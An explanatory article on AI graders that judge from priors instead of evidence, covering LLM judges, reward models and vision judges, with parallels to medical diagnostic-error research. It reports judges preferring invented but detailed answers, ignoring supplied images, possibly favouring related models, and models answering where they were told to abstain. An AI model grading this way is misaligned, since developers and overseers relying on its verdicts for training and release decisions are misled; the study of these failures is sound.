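# AI evaluators that judge from priors instead of inspecting the evidence

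## What graders do and what it means to judge from priors

AI models now grade much of the work that other AI models produce. A grader is any model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another system. It judges from priors when its verdict rests on what it expected beforehand rather than on the evidence in front of it. In one example from visual question answering, a user supplies a photograph of a park with a bench and asks for the park's name. One candidate answer avoids naming the park, while the other gives a name and cites an inscription on the bench. No name is visible in the photograph, and human annotators prefer the first answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave a model the same photograph and grading instructions, and it chose the answer with the invented name. When they asked the model the user's question directly,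 it replied that it could not tell from the image.

The model could read the photograph well enough, but it did not base its verdict on what it could read. The wrong answer's advantage was its informativeness, meaning how much detail, explanation or context an answer adds to a minimal reply, whether or not the additions are true.

### Kinds of grader and the uses of their verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with grading instructions and an artifact, which is the thing under evaluation, such as an answer, a proof or a code change. It returns a verdict in words or as a score. A vision judge also receives images. In single-answer (or pointwise) grading, the judge scores one response by itself. In pairwise grading, it compares two responses and picks the better one.

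The material a judge receives matters more than the wording of its prompt. A typical single-answer template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has slots for a question and a response, but none for a source. The judge must rate the response from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so it can rate accuracy only from its parametric knowledge, the facts it holds in its weights from training. For factual tasks where that knowledge may be unreliable, the guide suggests adding a reference answer.

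A reward model works differently. It returns a single number for an answer, and it learns to do so from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, give the usual training objective, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ( R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) )

where q is the query, a⁺ the preferred answer, a⁻ the rejected one, R the model's score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever feature of the answer produced the rise. If annotators mostly preferred detailed answers, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring detail. It usually offers no explanation that might reveal this, and its criteria come from its training data, so a developer cannot simply reword them as with a judge's prompt.

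Developers use both kinds of verdict to compare models on benchmarks, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that the results directly inform release decisions. In training, the verdict can be the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a pairwise version in which each output's reward is its average win rate against the other outputs in its group. Training this way took roughly six times as long as training with a single-answer judge. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, note that judges also label the examples that later models learn from. Graders also screen outputs for safety and moderation. Proposals for scalable oversight, in which a weaker evaluator, human or AI, supervises a more capable AI system, depend on verdicts that reflect the work itself.

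### Bayes' rule and the grader that does not check

A prior is what the grader expects before it checks the evidence. Evidence here means whatever would show whether the artifact is right: the image, the source text, a reference answer, a file, a test result. Bayes' rule states how the two ought to combine, and its odds form is the simplest to work with:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

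The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 90% chance corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a positive diagnostic test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

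Doctors use the same arithmetic. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) includes an example of a patient from a population in which 2.5% have a form of glaucoma. An eye scan that detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of healthy eyes has a likelihood ratio of 20, so a positive scan raises the probability from 2.5% to about 34% (Parikh and colleagues round the odds up and get 38%). In their table of interpretations, a ratio of 1 means no change in the likelihood of disease.

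Suppose that a grader receives 100 submissions, of which 90 are sound and 10 defective. Before any inspection, the odds that a given submission is sound are 9 to 1. If the grader inspects each one with a check that passes 90% of sound work and 20% of defective work, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the probability that the submission is sound to about 98%. A fail has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and lowers it to about 53%. A grader that does not check behaves as if the ratio were 1, so its odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the submission contains. This describes how the grader behaves and does not require the model to compute odds.

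A grader's prior can come from knowledge stored in its parameters during training, from the look of the artifact (as in the park case), or from the surrounding prompt. A strict Bayesian would count an answer's look as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, but for the question of checking it belongs with the prior, because a grader can take it in without consulting anything the answer had to conform to. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports on the effect of the prompt, using a judge that graded answers to questions about videos after reading a few labelled examples. When most of the labels were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. When the labels were equally skewed toward rejection, it stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. Whatever the mechanism, this asymmetry suggests that errors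 of this sort may not cancel out.

### When relying on a prior is reasonable

Checking takes time and money, and sometimes it cannot change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. A calculation for Rwanda found that tuberculosis treatment becomes worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 12%. The Xpert test is good at confirming the disease but poor at excluding it. For a patient at 17%, a negative result would bring the probability below 12%, so the test can change the decision. Above about 28%, the probability would stay over 12% even after a negative result, so the doctor may as well treat at once.

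By the same reasoning, whether the check is worth running on the 100 submissions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If passing a defect and rejecting sound work are equally bad, the grader should accept anything more likely sound than not. A submission that fails the check still has a 53% chance of being sound, so the check can't change the verdict and the grader loses nothing by skipping it. If passing a defect is four times as bad, the grader should accept only submissions with more than an 80% chance of being sound. A failed check then changes the verdict to reject, and a grader that runs the check passes 2 defects, while one that skips it passes all 10.

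A theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, and that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, generalizes the point. Free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises that value if there is any chance the evidence will affect the choice. The proof assumes that gathering the evidence does not change the thing under study, and that the decision-maker updates correctly on the result and acts on it. The theorem therefore does not apply to a grader that receives the evidence and rules against it regardless.

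### Missing, unused and overruled evidence

A verdict can fail to reflect the evidence for three separate reasons, and each calls for its own experiment.

A judge may lack the evidence because nobody supplied it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow an estimate, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs, understandably, since a cautious refusal is often the right response. The same judge flagged the error once it could also read the passages. Kumar and colleagues call these conditions the blind and the informed judge. A more capable blind judge would have more general knowledge, but it still could not work out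 what the three passages contained.

This problem is common in grading AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Whether an agent succeeded may depend on files, databases or live web pages that the written record leaves out. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that limiting the grader to a fixed set of materials then forces the verdict "onto the judge's priors". To test whether missing evidence is the problem, researchers can supply it and see whether the verdicts improve.

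A grader can also receive evidence and not use it. Removing the evidence tests for this. If the verdicts are about as accurate without the image as with it, the image was contributing little, and Zou and colleagues found this for vision judges. Supplying missing evidence compares the same two conditions, but there the sign of trouble is a large gap in accuracy, which shows that the grader lacked something it could use. In the removal test, a small gap shows that the grader makes little use of the evidence, provided the evidence was needed. If the better answer is obvious from the text alone, even a perfect grader would lose nothing without the image, so the removal test is most informative on items where the evidence determines the correct verdict.

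It is harder to show that a grader has overruled evidence, meaning that it read the evidence but judged from its prior anyway. The test is to give the grader evidence that contradicts what it believes and see which of the two its verdict follows. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and asked judges to grade candidate answers against the replacements. In their illustration, the new reference is the racing driver Lando Norris, and the judge marks the candidate answer incorrect even though it agrees with that reference. GPT-5 largely resisted the effect, but most of the other judges did not.

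The judge's task was to say whether the candidate matched the reference, and its opinion about racing drivers has no bearing on that question. The opinion may still be rational as a belief about the world, since someone with overwhelming prior odds against a statement should not abandon them because one reference asserts it. Lee and colleagues want a judge that can separate its own beliefs from the matching task for practical reasons, because facts change after training and some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers.

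A verdict that sides with the prior does not show whether the grader read the contrary evidence or skipped it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the items for and against a claim, then give a verdict with the list in front of them. In most of the cases studied, the judges had listed the counterevidence that they then ruled against. The result may not apply to judges that are not asked for such a list. The park verdict includes no similar record, so we cannot tell from that case alone whether the judge disregarded the photograph or noticed the missing name and preferred the fuller answer anyway.

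### How a grader that never checks can score 90%

All 100 submissions look plausible, so a grader that passes anything plausible passes all of them. It is right about 90 and misses all 10 defective ones. The comparison below sets it against a grader that checks, using the error rates given earlier.

| | Passes everything | Checks each submission |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions passed, of 90 | 90 | 81 |
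| Defects caught, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with the truth | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

Plain accuracy ranks the grader that never checks above the one that does. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of sound items that the grader passes and the share of defective items that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. Each rate is calculated within its own class, so the mix of sound and defective work does not affect the score. Collot and colleagues report a real choice between two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. One judge caught 63 violations and the other caught 47. The second had higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

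Youden's J is the rate at which a judge passes sound work minus the rate at which it passes defective work. It equals the fraction of any true difference between two models that shows up in the judge's figures. If one model's work is sound 90% of the time and another's 60%, the checking grader, with a J of 0.7, reports 83% and 62%, a gap of 21 points instead of 30. The grader that passes everything has a J of 0 and reports 100% for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that such a grader would give a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. Balanced accuracy weighs the two kinds of error equally, so when a missed defect is much worse than a false alarm, it is better to look at both rates.

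Pairwise grading needs the correction less, because a grader that always picked the left-hand answer would be right about half the time. A grader can still do well by relying on a prior that happens to correlate with quality. If the more detailed answer is better in two out of three pairs, a grader that always picks the more detailed answer scores 67%.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured a case close to the 90-in-100 one. In the study, 14 language models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid items and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge at exactly those two rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything, and its balanced accuracy would be about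 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Such rates do not show why a judge fails. A judge would miss most of the invalid feedback if it never read the student's program, or if it read the program carefully but misunderstood it. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

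## How medicine classifies diagnostic error, and how the classes fit graders

Physicians classify diagnostic errors by cause because each cause needs a different remedy. A doctor may have skipped the decisive test, misread its result, or worked in a clinic that could not run it. Researchers have recently begun applying these classes to language models.

### A review of 100 diagnostic errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) presents a classification that physicians still use. Graber and colleagues collected 100 errors involving internists, doctors who specialize in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The reviewers read each case's records and interviewed the clinicians where they could.

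They sorted the causes into three classes, which *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024) describes in more detail. No-fault errors arise from factors outside anyone's control, such as a disease that presents unusually or a patient who gives misleading information. System-related errors come from equipment, organization or communication. Cognitive errors are the clinician's own, and include gaps in knowledge and mistakes in gathering and weighing information.

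Seven of the 100 errors were purely no-fault. System-related factors contributed to 65 and cognitive factors to 74. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 19% were solely system-related and 28% solely cognitive, which leaves 46 errors with both kinds of cause. In the 93 cases that were not purely no-fault, Graber and colleagues counted 548 separate factors, or about six per case.

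They divided cognitive errors further, under four headings. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, later used the scheme on 88 students who worked through simulated cases of breathlessness, and their cases illustrate each heading:

- **Faulty knowledge.** A student read that a blood culture contained acid-resistant rods but could not remember which germ this indicates, and so missed tuberculosis.
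- **Faulty data gathering.** Students missed an inflammation of the heart muscle because they never opened the heart ultrasound, the one examination that could reveal it.
- **Faulty information processing.** A student noticed a patient's kidney failure but put the breathlessness down to an irregular heartbeat. The kidneys were the cause.
- **Faulty verification.** A student settled on a blood clot in the lung because the patient was young, had risk factors and fell ill suddenly. The patient was hyperventilating.

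The last example is premature closure, which Graber and colleagues define as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They found that it was the most common cause of error and that inadequate knowledge was an uncommon one.

### Croskerry's list of biases

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, approached the same errors through the psychology of judgment. His account rests on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Intuition relies on shortcuts that usually work, and a bias is a systematic way in which they fail. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, put the number of biases described in medicine at nearly 40. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic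 clinical reasoning*, adapted five of Croskerry's for use with language models. It is easy to imagine a grader showing each of them:

- **Anchoring** means fixating on a first impression despite contrary information. A grader reads an agent's claim that all tests passed, then sees a log with a failure in it, and still accepts the work.
- **Confirmation bias** means attending selectively to supporting evidence. A grader opens only the files that the agent's own report cites.
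- **Availability bias** means overweighting whatever comes to mind easily. A grader marks the standard answer to a famous puzzle as correct, although the question changed one condition.
- **Search satisficing** means ending the search after one plausible finding. A grader finds one bug in a program and looks no further.
- **Premature closure** means accepting a conclusion before verifying it adequately. A grader approves a proof after checking its opening steps.

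These definitions overlap. A doctor who spots one fracture on an X-ray and misses another has satisficed and arguably also closed prematurely. Graber and colleagues define premature closure in terms of neglected alternatives, while Braitsch and colleagues define it in terms of missing verification. A grader who verifies a claim carefully but never considers a rival answer would meet only the first definition.

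### Matching the classes to graders

The table sets Graber's classes beside the corresponding failures in a grader.

| Class | In a doctor | In a grader | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault | The disease presents in an unusual way | Nothing that survives of an agent's work shows the defect | Developers choose what to preserve, so the fault may be theirs |
| System-related | The clinic cannot run the test | The prompt has no slot for the source text | A doctor can send the patient elsewhere, but a judge limited to one reply cannot ask for anything |
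| Faulty knowledge | The doctor does not know what a stain indicates | A judge without a reference answer believes a false claim | When there is a reference, the judge's own knowledge can compete with it |
| Faulty data gathering | The doctor does not order the scan | A grader with access to a file never opens it | A grader that receives everything in its prompt has nothing to gather |
| Faulty information processing | The doctor notices a sign and discounts it | A grader reads about a failed test and treats it as harmless | From the verdict alone, this looks the same as not reading |
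| Faulty verification | The doctor stops at the first diagnosis that fits | A judge accepts the first plausible answer | A judge that returns only a score shows no first impression and no stopping point |

The distinction between system-related and cognitive errors is the hardest to apply to graders. In the example of the house with a second floor, the judge approved a needless refusal because nobody had shown it the retrieved passages. Hunter and colleagues point out that "error" can mean a departure from the truth or a departure from what was achievable with the information available at the time. The judge's verdict was an error only in the first sense. If the developers had given it a search tool and it hadn't used it, the same verdict would count as faulty data gathering. Classifying an error therefore requires knowing what information the grader could have obtained as well as what it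 concluded.

A grader is also a component that somebody selected. A flaw in a popular judge model can recur in every pipeline that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients. For the people who rely on a pipeline, a cognitive fault in the model is therefore also a system-related fault, which they can fix by replacing the judge.

The scheme has no obvious category for evidence that a grader overrules. The closest is misjudging the importance of a finding, which medicine classes as an information-processing error. But a doctor may be right to distrust an implausible laboratory result, whereas the judges that Lee and colleagues tested only had to compare an answer with a reference.

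A doctor usually has to come up with a diagnosis, while a grader receives a finished answer and decides whether to accept it. The closest medical parallel may be a doctor whose patient suggests a diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, discuss an experiment in which such suggestions influenced doctors' decisions. They accept the effect but argue that the experiment's design could not show which bias caused it. The doctors may have given the suggestion too much weight from the start (anchoring), or they may have looked for evidence that supported it and neglected the rest (confirmation bias).

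They recommend separating the two by recording what physicians suspect before they hear the suggestion, then watching which tests the physicians order. Both steps would be simple with a model, because a researcher can ask for the model's own answer before showing it the candidate answer, then log every file it opens.

### Hindsight and disagreement over labels

Graber and colleagues used more definitive information that came later to judge whether a diagnosis was an error. Their reviewers therefore knew in every case that something had gone wrong. Knowing this can make a quick workup look careless, even if it might have looked efficient had the diagnosis been right.

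Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured this effect. They recruited 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis and asked them to read eight cases and pick out the biases present from a list. In half the cases the outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct, and in the other half that it was incorrect. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also failed to agree on which biases were present, with kappa values for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

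The cases were deliberately ambiguous, however, so the result does not show that physicians would disagree as much about an obvious example. Croskerry (2012), who defends the bias account, argues in *Perspectives on Diagnostic Failure and Patient Safety* that chart reviews also tend to miss diagnostic failures altogether, because progress notes and discharge summaries do not discuss them. If so, the reviews understate how often diagnosis fails, but that does not make the labels more reliable.

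A better reply is to collect physicians' reasoning while they are making the diagnosis. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* did this by having physicians explain their own conclusions, and again found premature closure among the most common causes of error.

The explanations in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* let the researchers assign a cause with more certainty than a chart would allow. Braun and colleagues likewise had each student write down the reasons for a diagnosis. A second rater coded 11% of these explanations and agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.86). But both raters knew that the diagnoses were wrong, so they could have shared a hindsight bias.

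Another option is to classify errors by the situation that produced them, not the doctor's state of mind. In *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022) drew 661 disease-specific and 21 generic "pitfalls" from incident reports, malpractice claims and other sources. Pitfalls are recurrent patterns of error that can involve both the clinician and the system. A comparable entry for graders might read "cautious refusal, retrieved passages not shown". A developer can act on that without deciding whether the judge was anchored.

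An annotator who knows that a grader's verdict was wrong will probably find more faults in the reasoning behind it, the same problem that Zwaan and colleagues found in medicine. Mixing correct and incorrect verdicts, without telling annotators which is which, would reduce the effect.

### Bias or lack of knowledge

Even when a doctor clearly stopped too early, the label "premature closure" may not explain why. A doctor who has never heard of a disease cannot consider it, and to a reviewer this looks like premature closure. Critics of the bias account argue that much of what reviewers call bias is this lack of knowledge.

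The students' results fit that argument. They got 304 of 704 cases wrong, and Braun and colleagues attributed about 41% of these errors to inadequate knowledge or skills and only 10% to premature closure. Students know less than experienced internists. Braun and colleagues also suggest that Graber's reviewers, who had less detail about the doctors' reasoning, may have attributed some errors to other causes when the doctors lacked knowledge.

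Their software recorded which of 12 screens of information each student opened, which helps distinguish students who skipped important information from those who saw it and still got the diagnosis wrong. Of the 28 students who missed the inflamed heart muscle, 19 had skipped an important piece of information. Of the 45 who missed a collapsed lung, only 6 had done so. Most of the others had the information they needed, and the most common problem was that they could not interpret it. Among the students who skipped a test, some did not know which one they needed, some did not see its relevance to the case, and some had never considered the disease it would reveal.

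Defenders of the bias account can cite evidence that premature closure makes up a larger share of experts' errors than of students', and Hartigan and colleagues report that experienced physicians are more likely to commit to a diagnosis early. But the larger share does not imply a higher rate. If experience removes errors caused by ignorance, premature closure will account for more of the remaining errors even if it happens no more often. Trials of debiasing in clinicians have had mixed results, so they do not settle the dispute either.

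The question is easier to test with graders. For example, ignorance does not explain the verdict on the park photograph, because the same model declined to name the park when asked directly. A researcher can also give a model the missing fact and rerun it with no memory of its first attempt, which is impossible with a doctor who has already diagnosed the patient.

### Models that answer when no option is right

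In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They removed the correct option from 250 of the questions and instructed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On those 250 questions, the models still chose an answer between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. The range was almost the same on a second set of questions, from African medical schools.

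A stricter prompt required the models to abstain unless they were highly confident. On MedQA, this lowered the average rate of answering when they should have abstained from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also answered fewer intact questions correctly. The other four models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on intact questions.

Handler and colleagues call this behavior premature closure, which they define as committing to an answer when the available information does not support a safe one. The label fits the multiple-choice test only loosely, because the models had the full description of the patient but failed to reject all the options. They may have had a strong prior that exam questions have a correct option. A model that puts the odds of this at 99 to 1 would need evidence 99 times as likely if no option is correct just to reach even odds.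 Alternatively, the model may not have known the right answer and believed one of the wrong ones. The intact and altered sets used different questions, so the comparison cannot show whether a model knew the answer to a question on which it failed to abstain.

The researchers also tested open-ended conversations. When a patient's question lacked necessary context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for it in 73% to 96% of cases. When the question hinted at an emergency, they failed to respond with due caution in only 5% to 36%. This suggests the models react to signs of danger more reliably than to missing information.

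The models' ranking changed from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest failure rate on the multiple-choice questions and the lowest (59%) on 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The ranking would probably be more stable if premature closure were a single trait. A result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, including grading.

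The multiple-choice figures come from counting answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the open-ended responses, and both were also among the models tested. The two judges agreed fairly well (kappa 0.685), and the main results use GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 did best on the ordinary conversations but not on the provocative queries, so there is no clear sign that it favored itself.

A pairwise judge given two wrong answers is in much the same position as a model given an altered question with no correct option, and many prompts do not even let the judge reply "neither".

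### Models that have to ask for the evidence

Doctors have to request the evidence that an exam question supplies. Braitsch and colleagues built a test that requires models to do the same, using 20 difficult cases of blood disease, mostly cancers. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the final choice of treatment. In each round, a model could request one item of information at a time, such as a biopsy or a genetic test, before committing to a diagnosis and a plan. The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%.

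The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, even though that round contained the genetic results that often determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge, but the correlation does not establish this. A stronger model may both have more medical knowledge and request more information, and a model without knowledge of why a mutation matters has no basis for requesting the test for it. Braun and colleagues found the same ambiguity in why students skipped tests.

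The study also reports anchoring, because 66% of diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round were still not fully correct in the third. But 51% of the initially correct diagnoses later stopped counting as correct, mostly because the later rounds required a more exact subtype of the disease. Cases that are hard at the start are often hard at the end, so a model's diagnoses could remain less than fully correct without anchoring.

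### A model as the annotator of biases

To identify the biases more directly, Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label 1,008 written records of reasoning from 17 of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The labels covered the five biases listed earlier and process errors such as invented findings and contradictions. Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common.

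A model acting as annotator may be lenient toward itself or related models. The annotator found 13 errors in 300 records from Claude models, or about 4 per 100, and 80 errors in 708 records from other models, or about 11 per 100. That difference could reflect favoritism, or the Claude models could have made fewer errors, since they also did well on the diagnostic score, which a different model, GPT-5 Mini, assigned. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

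A shared blind spot would be harder to detect. If Claude Opus 4.6 accepts a thin workup when it makes a diagnosis, it may also accept one when it reviews someone else's diagnosis. It would then miss the same error in every model, and comparing the models would not reveal the blind spot.

The annotator may also have judged by appearance. It rated 91% of the records as high-quality reasoning and found errors in only 89 of the 1,008, yet 58% of final-round diagnoses across all models were not fully correct. Braitsch and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason coherently from too little information, but a grader that gave credit for fluent explanations would produce the same numbers.

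One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 records. At the rate the annotator reported, it would contain only four or five records with a labelled error, too few to tell whether the labels are right. The scheme also left out incomplete workups and missed findings, because other parts of the study measured them. The labels therefore provide little information about unrequested evidence, the study's main subject. The scheme did assess each step by the information the model had at the time, which guards against one form of hindsight.

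The request counts are better evidence than the labels because they record what the models did. They still depend on GPT-5 Mini, which matched each request to the list of available items. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini also scored the diagnoses, although it was one of the models being tested. The researchers had a stronger check on these scores, from a hematologist who independently scored 1,007 items and agreed well with the model (weighted kappa 0.80).

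An experiment can test for anchoring without any annotator. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who each had two conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening with symptoms of a different condition each time. The patient was the same, so a consistent shift in the diagnosis must come from the opening. GPT-5.6 anchored on whichever condition the opening suggested and kept asking about it. It found the other condition mainly when a symptom already revealed pointed to it. By Martínez and Martínez's criteria, the one-sided questions suggest confirmation bias as well as anchoring, but the effect of the opening is clear under either label.

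Kesmen and colleagues also compared how models performed when they had to ask questions and when they received the full record. On cases from one of the two sources, Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the exact set of conditions 8% of the time when it had to ask and 26% with the full record. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 8% and 11%. A simple statistical model recovered between 79% and 99% of the sets from the same records, so the records contained the information needed. Failing to ask explains part of the poor performance, but the models also failed to use findings they had been given.

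## Removing the image from a vision judge

The judge in the park example preferred an invented name to an honest admission that none was visible, but one verdict cannot show how often vision judges neglect their images. To find out, Zou and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of answers twice, once with the image and once without it. They call the difference the image reliance score:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

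Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that human annotators preferred. The main benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, has 7,756 pairs of answers to tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading text in photographs. GPT-4o scored 66.45% with the images and 65.46% without them, so its image reliance score was 0.99 points. None of the six judges tested gained 3 points or more from the images, and two open models did slightly better without them. On VL-RewardBench, a second benchmark of items that several smaller models got wrong, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points.

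The images had plenty of room to help, because GPT-4o still got a third of the pairs wrong with them in its prompt.

### A preference for the fuller answer

To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair. It saw the question and both answers but not the image, and its instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail and to ignore correctness. The researchers then split the pairs by whether the answer that humans preferred was also the more informative one, and subtracted the judge's accuracies:

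informativeness bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative

GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the preferred answer was the more informative one and 26.3% of the time when it was not, a bias of 59.0 percentage points. The table gives results for three judges on the main benchmark, as percentages and percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama-3.2-Vision-90B |
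|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image | 66.5 | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| Accuracy without the image | 65.5 | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is more informative | 85.3 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is less informative | 26.3 | 39.3 | 29.3 |
| Informativeness bias | 59.0 | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| Informativeness bias with answer lengths matched | 44.6 | 33.7 | 40.2 |

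Informativeness points to the wrong answer in 32% of the benchmark's pairs. GPT-4o scores 26.3% on those pairs and 85.3% on the rest, so its overall accuracy is about 66% (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3). If half the pairs were misleading, it would score about 56% (0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3), not far above guessing. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark to have equal numbers of each kind, the judges' accuracies fell to around 55%.

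Always picking the more informative answer would score 68% on the original mix, slightly better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o comes close to following that rule, picking the more informative answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is better and in 74% of the pairs where it is worse. If we treat choosing the more informative answer as a pass, Youden's J is only about 0.12.

### Is it only length?

Informative answers tend to be long, and earlier studies found that LLM judges favor long answers. When the pairs are split by length, GPT-4o's gap is 32.9 points, which is large but well below the 59.0 points when they are split by informativeness.

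To separate the preference for informative answers from the preference for longer ones, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and extra words, without adding information. They kept the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Across four judges and both benchmarks, the remaining bias ranged from 26 to 45.5 points.

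Length therefore accounts for part of the bias, but probably not most of it. The control has a weakness, because padding makes the shorter answer worse to read, and that answer is usually the less informative one. A judge that dislikes repetition would have a new reason to choose the more informative answer, which would keep the measured bias high. Zou and colleagues also conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias, but the experiment does not establish that, since a judge could prefer length and informativeness independently.

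### Labels and difficulty

The bias measure uses human preferences as the ground truth. Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in these preferences and corrected them by hand. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that gave a count of 27 flags for a photograph that clearly showed many more.

Any remaining annotation mistakes would inflate the apparent bias. If the annotators chose the wrong answer in a random 10% of pairs, and 32% of pairs looked misleading according to their labels, nearly a quarter of that 32% would be mislabeled. A judge that was always right would agree with the labels on 77% of those pairs and 96% of the others, so it would appear to have a bias of about 19 points, which is substantial but far below 59.

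The informativeness labels look sound. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 91% and 94% of the time. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an unrelated open model, had an equally large bias of 60.2 points, so the bias probably isn't just a result of GPT-4o serving as both labeler and judge.

The misleading pairs may also be harder, since they often depend on a small visual detail. But difficulty alone would lower accuracy only to about 50%, and GPT-4o scores 26%, so something draws it toward the wrong answer. This does not show that it could have seen the right one. A judge that cannot make out the relevant detail might reasonably fall back on a rule that works in 68% of pairs, and it would then fail on the exceptions.

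### What a small accuracy gap can hide

Zou and colleagues' other results suggest that they overstate the problem when they describe the judges as nearly blind to images. Removing the image increased the informativeness bias of every judge they compared, by as much as 18.6 points. The image also helped more on the misleading pairs than on the rest.

These effects can coexist with a tiny image reliance score because gains and losses offset each other. Suppose the image raises a judge's overall accuracy by 1 point and lowers its bias by 10. If 32% of pairs are misleading, accuracy rises by 7.8 points on those pairs and falls by 2.2 on the others. *JMed48k* (2026), which tests models on Japanese medical licensing questions, found the same kind of offset. Removing the images changed whether the answer was correct on 16.3% of questions, but the gains and losses nearly canceled.

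The benchmarks may also be partly responsible. According to *Seeing without Looking* (2026), scores on standard vision benchmarks stay stable when researchers weaken the visual evidence, because models can often answer from coarse cues about the scene.

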